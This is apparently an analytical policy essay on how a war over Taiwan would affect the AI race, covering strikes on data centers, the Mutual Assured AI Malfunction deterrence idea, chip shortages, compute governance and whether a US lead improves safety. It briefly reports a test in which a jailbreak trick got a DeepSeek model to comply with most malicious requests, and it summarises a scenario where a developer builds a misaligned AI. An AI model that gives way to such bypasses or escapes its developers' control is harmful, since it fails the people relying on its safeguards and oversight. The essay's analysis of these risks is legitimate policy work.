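Washington would care more in the third case than in the others, since losing a large cluster would set back one of its leading AI companies. But a threat to fight for the cluster has the same flaw as a threat to fight for the fabs, because the war would probably destroy it. The attacks on Gulf data centers can't show whether attacking American data centers would bring the United States into a war, because it was already fighting Iran, but they do suggest that American ownership makes a site more likely to be attacked. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* argues that the sites became targets because Gulf governments had sided with Washington on AI and the American military then used such centers. The magazine belongs to the pro-restraint Quincy Institute, but Iranian state media said much the same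 when they listed the offices and infrastructure of American technology companies as legitimate targets.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A data center could also become a target because of the AI inside it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe this danger and propose a system of deterrence based on it, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

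MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. A government that saw a rival close to superintelligence would fear for its survival and sabotage the project before it succeeded. Each side would expect this and hold back from a bid for dominance. The sabotage could begin with spying and hidden interference, move on to open cyberattacks, and end with strikes on data centers and a wider conflict. MAIM is mostly deterrence by denial, since it threatens to break the project itself, while nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja add that MAIM can therefore work even if nobody finds out who did the damage.

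Critics doubt that sabotage would achieve enough. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, notes that the computer worm Stuxnet probably damaged only 11 percent of the Iranian uranium centrifuges it could have reached. Developers can restart a spoiled training run from a saved copy. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, American and Chinese players regularly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed AI progress but never stopped it. If sabotage only delays a rival, deterrence requires a worse threat, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which makes it much more dangerous.

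Another objection is that nobody knows what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks suggests a line at "intelligence recursion", when thousands of AI systems do AI research without people. MIRI replies that progress towards this is gradual, so there may never be one clear moment to act, and a foreign government might have very little time left once it noticed. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* also argues that rivals cannot see each other's progress well enough. Wildeford disputes the comparison with nuclear weapons in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. He and Oscar Delaney have also questioned whether either country could get far enough ahead to justify an attack, since the two are only months apart.

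Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most of these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. They think vague red lines can deter, as American warnings about cyberattacks on the power grid seem to have done, and that threats of sabotage could push governments to accept inspections. Their argument is persuasive about the motive to sabotage, but less so about stability. A government that can't see what its rival is doing may hit a harmless project or miss a dangerous one, and talks would help only if both sides let inspectors in.

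### A cluster within range of Chinese missiles

Both sides of this debate have paid little attention to where the data centers are, so what follows about Taiwan is inference. A Chinese missile strike on a cluster in Taiwan would hit territory that China claims and that no treaty obliges the United States to defend, whereas a strike on one in Texas would be an attack on the American homeland. Beijing would therefore find it much easier to carry out a threat to strike a cluster in Taiwan. Washington has no comparable target, because China's large data centers are on its own mainland.

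Someone who accepts MAIM might welcome frontier training in Taiwan. A government that can stop a rival's project has less reason to panic about it, so putting American frontier work within reach of Chinese missiles could reassure Beijing. The reassurance would last only while the project could not continue elsewhere. A developer with its weights in Oregon and 60 percent of its chips in America would lose a few months in a strike, perhaps longer if the fabs were lost too. The backups that make hosting in Taiwan tolerable for the company would therefore also remove nearly all of the reassurance for Beijing.

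Hendrycks and colleagues want large AI data centers built far from cities, so that a strike on one would kill few people. They also doubt that any site above ground could be defended against hypersonic missiles. Taiwan's large data centers would have to go on the crowded western plain, near the power lines and chip factories, where a strike could kill many civilians. Taipei and Washington would also struggle to tell whether the missiles were meant to stop an AI project or to open an invasion, and might respond as if an invasion had begun.

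Hosting lowers r in the earlier calculation, (q − r) × L, because a Chinese attack would then do more to reduce the chance of an American lead. The change is close to zero for the present capacity and for one gigawatt. It could matter in the third case if that developer were the one about to make a breakthrough.

Iran, which was not competing in an AI race, threatened Stargate UAE to protect its own power plants. China could likewise warn that it would destroy an American company's data center in Taiwan if the US Navy tried to break a blockade. The company would then have a reason to lobby against intervention, so its presence could weaken the American commitment that Taipei hoped it would strengthen.

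MIRI would prefer to draw warning lines earlier, at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of compute, which outsiders can monitor more easily. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the same two things, data centers and chip supply chains, as targets in the extreme stages of sabotage. A large frontier cluster in Taiwan would put both kinds of target on one island.

### Why Taiwan wants data centers anyway

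The government's main reason for backing AI centers is control over its own computing. In April 2026 the Ministry of Digital Affairs invited private companies to build and run AI centers that would give part of their capacity to government agencies and researchers free or at a discount. Its announcement, *MODA Announces Policies on the “BOO Project for AI Computing Power Centers”*, mentions precision medicine, smart transportation and help for small companies, and ties the project to technological self-reliance. According to Chuang (2026), in *Taiwan eases investment rules for AI center infrastructure projects*, the state is short of money for such centers and would struggle to run them at a profit, so it offers tax incentives instead.

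These projects are small. A center qualifies with 15 petaflops of computing power, which a little over 200 H100s can supply. That may be enough for the government's most important needs in a crisis. If China cut the cables, a hospital in Taichung could not use models running in Virginia, but it could use a local center for as long as the center had power. AWS's advice to move abroad made sense for Gulf customers whose cables still worked, but an island under blockade needs some computing at home as well as copies of its data overseas. The ministry requires off-site backups, though its announcement does not specify whether they must be outside Taiwan.

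Taiwan also has a commercial interest in hosting data centers, which give its server makers a place to test new equipment and sell higher-margin services. None of this requires an American developer to train its best models on the island.

The case for inviting a frontier cluster to Taiwan rests on strengthening ties to the United States, and Taiwan is already doing that in other ways. Google is expanding its Taiwanese offices by 60 percent because local partners are doing more of the work on its AI infrastructure, according to *Google to expand Taiwan office space by 60% amid AI infrastructure push* (Focus Taiwan, 2026). Nvidia expects to start building a headquarters in Taipei by the end of 2026. *Nvidia's Taipei hub pushes power demand to 240MW* (Liu, 2026) describes the city's worries about supplying the electricity. Offices like these bring American employees and investment to the island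 without giving China a frontier cluster to capture.

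## Would losing Taiwan's chips make AI development safer or more dangerous?

A war over Taiwan would do enormous harm regardless of its effect on AI. Some people who fear advanced AI still think a chip shortage would have the benefit of slowing its development. Others expect a war to make AI more dangerous, because frightened governments would rush the work and hide it. Losing Taiwan's factories would also affect plans to regulate AI through its chips, since most of these plans rely on a few companies making nearly all the chips.

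### The case that a shortage would buy time

Chip manufacturing already limits how fast companies can add compute, as CNAS reported, so losing Taiwan's factories would slow the growth of the largest models. The forecast behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, attributes about half of past AI progress to more compute and the rest to better algorithms. If compute stopped growing for two years while algorithms improved at the usual rate, AI would make about one year's progress. The delay could be longer, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms, as Anthropic argues in *2028* (2026), a paper in favor of a large American lead. It could be shorter for the leading developers, which could take compute from other users.

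Safety researchers could use the extra time to work on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its designers intend. Rendall and colleagues write that developing AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than developing it safely. If they are right, slowing the race gives the safer approach a better chance.

The strongest claims for limiting chips come from the discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. One person who had worked on the project suggested that heavily restricting the supply of compute might by itself delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years, even if algorithms kept improving. Another participant preferred a world with as little compute as possible, because the theoretical safety research they trusted hardly uses any. Participants commonly worried that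 researchers might find an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, in which case limiting chips would not help for long.

Governments could agree to the restrictions these people want, keep them in place for decades and plan how to use the time, whereas a wartime shortage would end when factories reopened. Much current safety research also needs compute because it tests the newest models. A company short of chips would have to divide them among customers, new models and safety tests, and in wartime it would probably cut back on the tests.

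### Haste, secrecy and military use

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a LessWrong essay, speculates that if leaders came to take AGI seriously during a war, there would be attacks on chip factories and data centers, secret government projects, and little room for safety research or coordination. It also speculates that the two sides might sabotage each other enough to delay AGI significantly.

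According to the essay, there is a decent chance that war would come before either government paid much attention to AGI. AI companies would then face the same chip shortage as everyone else, and the slowdown could be fairly harmless for safety. That is less likely now than when the race began, because a president who has declared that whoever wins AI wins would probably treat the remaining chips as a war asset.

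Secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to notice or criticize a dangerous project. War would also end most cooperation between American and Chinese safety researchers. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has reason to share safety methods even with an enemy. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. But the two countries were not fighting each other directly, and a government at war would find it much harder to justify giving technical help to its enemy.

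A shortage would slow frontier training more than military AI, which needs far fewer chips. According to Anthropic, the PLA is already buying commercial Chinese systems, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Rendall and colleagues worry that faster automated warfare would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and that a state losing ground might let AI make nuclear launch decisions. The Soviet Union built a partly automated launch system, known as the "dead hand". A war over Taiwan would therefore encourage some of the most dangerous uses of AI while slowing development of the largest models.

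### When the chips come back

If the factories survived, supply would return quickly. If deliveries resumed at the planned rate after the nine-month blockade in the earlier calculation, the stock of AI compute would triple over the next nine months instead of doubling. Developers would also apply any better algorithms they had found during the shortage to all the new chips at once, so capabilities could rise faster than safety researchers were used to. If the fighting had destroyed the factories, recovery would take years and there would be no such surge.

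When chip supply recovers, it might also go to different buyers. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that Washington could loosen its export controls as part of a settlement, or even let China have technology from TSMC or ASML. A president who saw AI mainly as a market for American companies might consider this a minor concession. China would then come out of the crisis with better access to chips than before, and the American lead would shrink even if American companies regained all their suppliers.

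### AI 2027 with a war over Taiwan

*AI 2027* follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. China steals an OpenBrain model called Agent-2, and the story then splits into two endings. In the race ending, OpenBrain continues development and builds a misaligned AI. In the slowdown ending, it uses its lead to stop and make its AI safe, and that AI is strong enough to constrain the weaker Chinese one.

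*Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, another online essay, reruns this story with a war that destroys Taiwan's factories in March or November 2026. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. Both dates have passed without a war, but the essay's calculation is still the most explicit attempt to work out how a war would change the time available for caution.

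In the essay, OpenBrain has about nine times as much compute as DeepCent in May 2025. OpenBrain's compute grows about 3.4-fold a year and DeepCent's fivefold. The war cuts OpenBrain's new supply to between a twelfth and an eighteenth of what it was. Washington then gives OpenBrain its rivals' chips, which multiplies its compute by 2.5, and Beijing does the same for DeepCent in May 2026.

The essay uses two rules for how compute affects research speed. In the first, speed grows with the square root of compute, so four times as many chips make research twice as fast. In the second, which suits a time when AI systems do the research themselves, speed grows in proportion to compute.

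| War begins | Speed of research grows with | Result in the essay |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Square root of compute, Agent-2 stolen | American lead of three months; a safe slowdown impossible or highly unlikely |
| November 2026 | Square root of compute, Agent-2 stolen | Lead of eight months; slowing down might let DeepCent overtake |
| March 2026 | Compute | Companies level after 37 months; no slowdown possible |
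| November 2026 | Compute | Companies level after 41 months |

Under the square-root rule, the United States keeps a useful lead if nobody steals Agent-2. Theft does more damage during a chip shortage because the thief gets a model it could not have trained on its own, and the victim cannot buy enough new chips to pull ahead again.

The results depend heavily on the assumption that a war would not slow the growth of China's compute. The essay states that both countries would have to manage with domestic chips, but its code slows only OpenBrain. DeepCent's compute keeps growing fivefold a year through the war, and if the war begins in March 2026, it passes OpenBrain's by July 2027. If the code also cut DeepCent's new supply to an eighteenth, OpenBrain would still have more than five times as much compute as DeepCent in July 2027. Cutting both companies' supply is more realistic because Huawei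 makes few chips. On the rough estimates used earlier for a cutoff at the end of 2026, China's stock of compute would grow by only about a fifth in the first year of a war.

A war would therefore probably narrow the American lead in chips over several years, but by much less in the first year than the essay implies. The lead in models could shrink faster, since China can copy or steal them. *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* reaches the opposite result because in its scenario China is the country that depends on Taiwan. Trade restrictions have limited American imports from the island, and China expects to dominate in compute for a while. China invades in late 2026, TSMC's engineers destroy their own plant, and China loses its advantage.

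### Why compute governance relies on a few factories

Taiwan's chip industry also affects AI risk through compute governance, the regulation of AI by controlling or monitoring the chips it needs. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three reasons why chips are easier to regulate than data or algorithms. Large training runs use buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, governments can deny access to advanced chips, and officials can count the operations a chip performs.

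The main tools for controlling AI chips work better when few factories make them. A chip registry would give every advanced chip an identity number at the factory and record where it went until someone scrapped it. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants made chips on processes finer than 14 nanometers, so a registry would have few factories to cover. Export controls work because governments have only a handful of suppliers to restrict. Under a treaty, inspectors could compare a country's declared chips with factory records, and a gap would suggest a hidden data center.

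Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares chips with nuclear technology. Each good with both civilian and military uses on the main nuclear export control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which only countries with certified AI regulation could import the most advanced chips. Access to the chips would be the reward for joining, so the agreement would have little to offer if a war stopped production.

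### A closing window

Ansari reviewed 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and rated how ready each one was. Governments can already use export controls, cloud companies' records and physical inspections. The tools that a treaty between rivals would need most are the least developed. They include meters inside chips that count operations, cryptographic proof of how a company trained a model, and switches that disable a chip without a valid license.

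Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop mechanisms inside chips, and that it would take another four years for enough data centers to have the new hardware. If work began in January 2027, the mechanisms would be in wide use between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Ansari expects the concentration of chipmaking to last until about 2032 on a pessimistic view and 2036 on an optimistic one. On the pessimistic view, even the fastest schedule would finish at about the time governments lost their leverage. These dates are rough, since the ratings are one researcher's reading of published work and no company has built a full prototype of the more ambitious mechanisms.

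Three trends are limiting how long compute governance can remain effective. Chinese and other manufacturers are learning to make better chips, newer algorithms need less compute for the same result, and developers are learning to spread training across many sites. The last two would weaken compute governance even if every advanced chip still came from Taiwan.

Moving production from Taiwan to Arizona does little harm to this kind of governance. The same company would make the chips with the same Dutch machines, and the United States already wants to control where they go. The move could help, since a registry that relied on Taiwan would lose most of its records and leverage in a war. Production that spread to many companies in many countries would be harder to track.

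China's self-sufficiency would be far more damaging. No registry would cover the chips SMIC makes for Huawei unless Beijing joined it, and American export controls could not restrict them. Ansari describes a game-theoretic model by other researchers in which very strict controls speed up a rival's own chipmaking and very loose ones let it evade them. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, part of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty to prevent superintelligence, therefore puts tighter limits on chipmaking tools than on chips. Chips last only a few years, but a country that built its own factories and then left the treaty could make them for many more. Ben Thompson's plan for deterring China would also sell it chips but withhold the tools to make them. The two proposals have different aims, but both try to keep China from making its own advanced chips.

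A war that halted chip production for a long time would delay safeguards built into chips, because those reach data centers only when companies install new hardware. Inspectors could still do some monitoring of older chips by attaching separate devices to them, and software could check the location of some existing chips, such as the H100. Governments would also rebuild chipmaking at home, and each would have reason to keep its factories secret from its enemies. However, the existing stock of chips would be easier to count once it stopped growing, provided the governments concerned still let inspectors count it.

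In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts that a treaty on this scale is realistic even in peacetime. The plan in *AI 2040* would have governments declare about 99 percent of the world's AI compute, but work on much of the technology for checking those declarations is behind schedule or has not started. *AI 2040* itself gives the plan a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening and estimates a 48 percent chance that the agreement would collapse or suffer serious damage within ten years. Friedman also objects that *AI 2040* treats Taiwan as a side issue, when Taiwan would bargain over its own security guarantees and sovereignty. Beijing would have to accept an agreement that relied on the cooperation of a government it does not recognize.

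### Does a lead buy safety?

Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months in AI by 2028, mainly by tightening export controls and stopping Chinese companies from copying American models. It argues that when rivals are close, companies release models sooner and governments hesitate to regulate. A large lead, in its view, would leave room for caution and put Washington in a better position to discuss safety with Beijing.

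There is some evidence for this view, though Anthropic has a commercial interest in promoting it. In 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety evaluations. A US government testing center found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners, and Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. A company with a rival just behind it might have released the model to everyone sooner.

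Critics reply that a lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses it for that purpose. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States could use part of its lead to work on alignment during an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues answer that the Trump administration wants global dominance in AI and has shown little concern for alignment. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help someone establish a dictatorship in the United States.

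Katzke and Futerman make a more basic objection. They argue that a lead would be decisive only if AI improved too quickly for rivals to catch up, and that such AI would also be the hardest to control. So the more strongly someone believes the race will be decisive, the more reason they have to fear losing control of AI by rushing to win.

The AI race could also help cause the war that would disrupt it, because Beijing would have more reason to attack preventively as the American lead grew. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, imagines China learning that the United States will reach superintelligence three months before it does. China might then consider something as drastic as striking American data centers, though its fear of losing the race could also lead to a deal.

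An example with invented numbers helps separate these objections. Suppose that pursuing a lead gives the United States 18 months over China instead of 6 but raises the chance of war from 10 to 15 percent, and that a war would cut the lead to 3 months either way. The expected lead is then about 16 months if the United States pursues it and 6 if it doesn't. The danger of losing the lead in a war is therefore a weak reason not to seek one. The stronger reasons are the deaths in a war, the possibility that it would turn nuclear, and the danger that hurried developers would lose control of their AI.

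Katzke and Futerman think both governments would prefer mutual restraint to racing if each could trust the other. Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 10, racing alone at 7, a race between both at 3, and holding back while the other races at 0. If x is the chance that the other side holds back, restraint is the better choice when

10x > 7x + 3(1 − x), which means x > 0.5.

If racing alone looked more dangerous and its value fell to 4, a one-in-three chance that the other side would hold back would be enough for the government to hold back too. If the government valued racing alone at 12, it would race whatever it expected the other side to do. Anthropic and its critics disagree partly about the value of racing alone, because it depends on how likely a leader is to keep control of its own AI.

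Inspections can make the United States and China each more confident that the other is holding back on AI, and they would be easier while a few factories make nearly all the chips. A war over Taiwan would reduce that confidence and could destroy those factories. AI development would slow, but neither government would have much reason to believe that the other was holding back.
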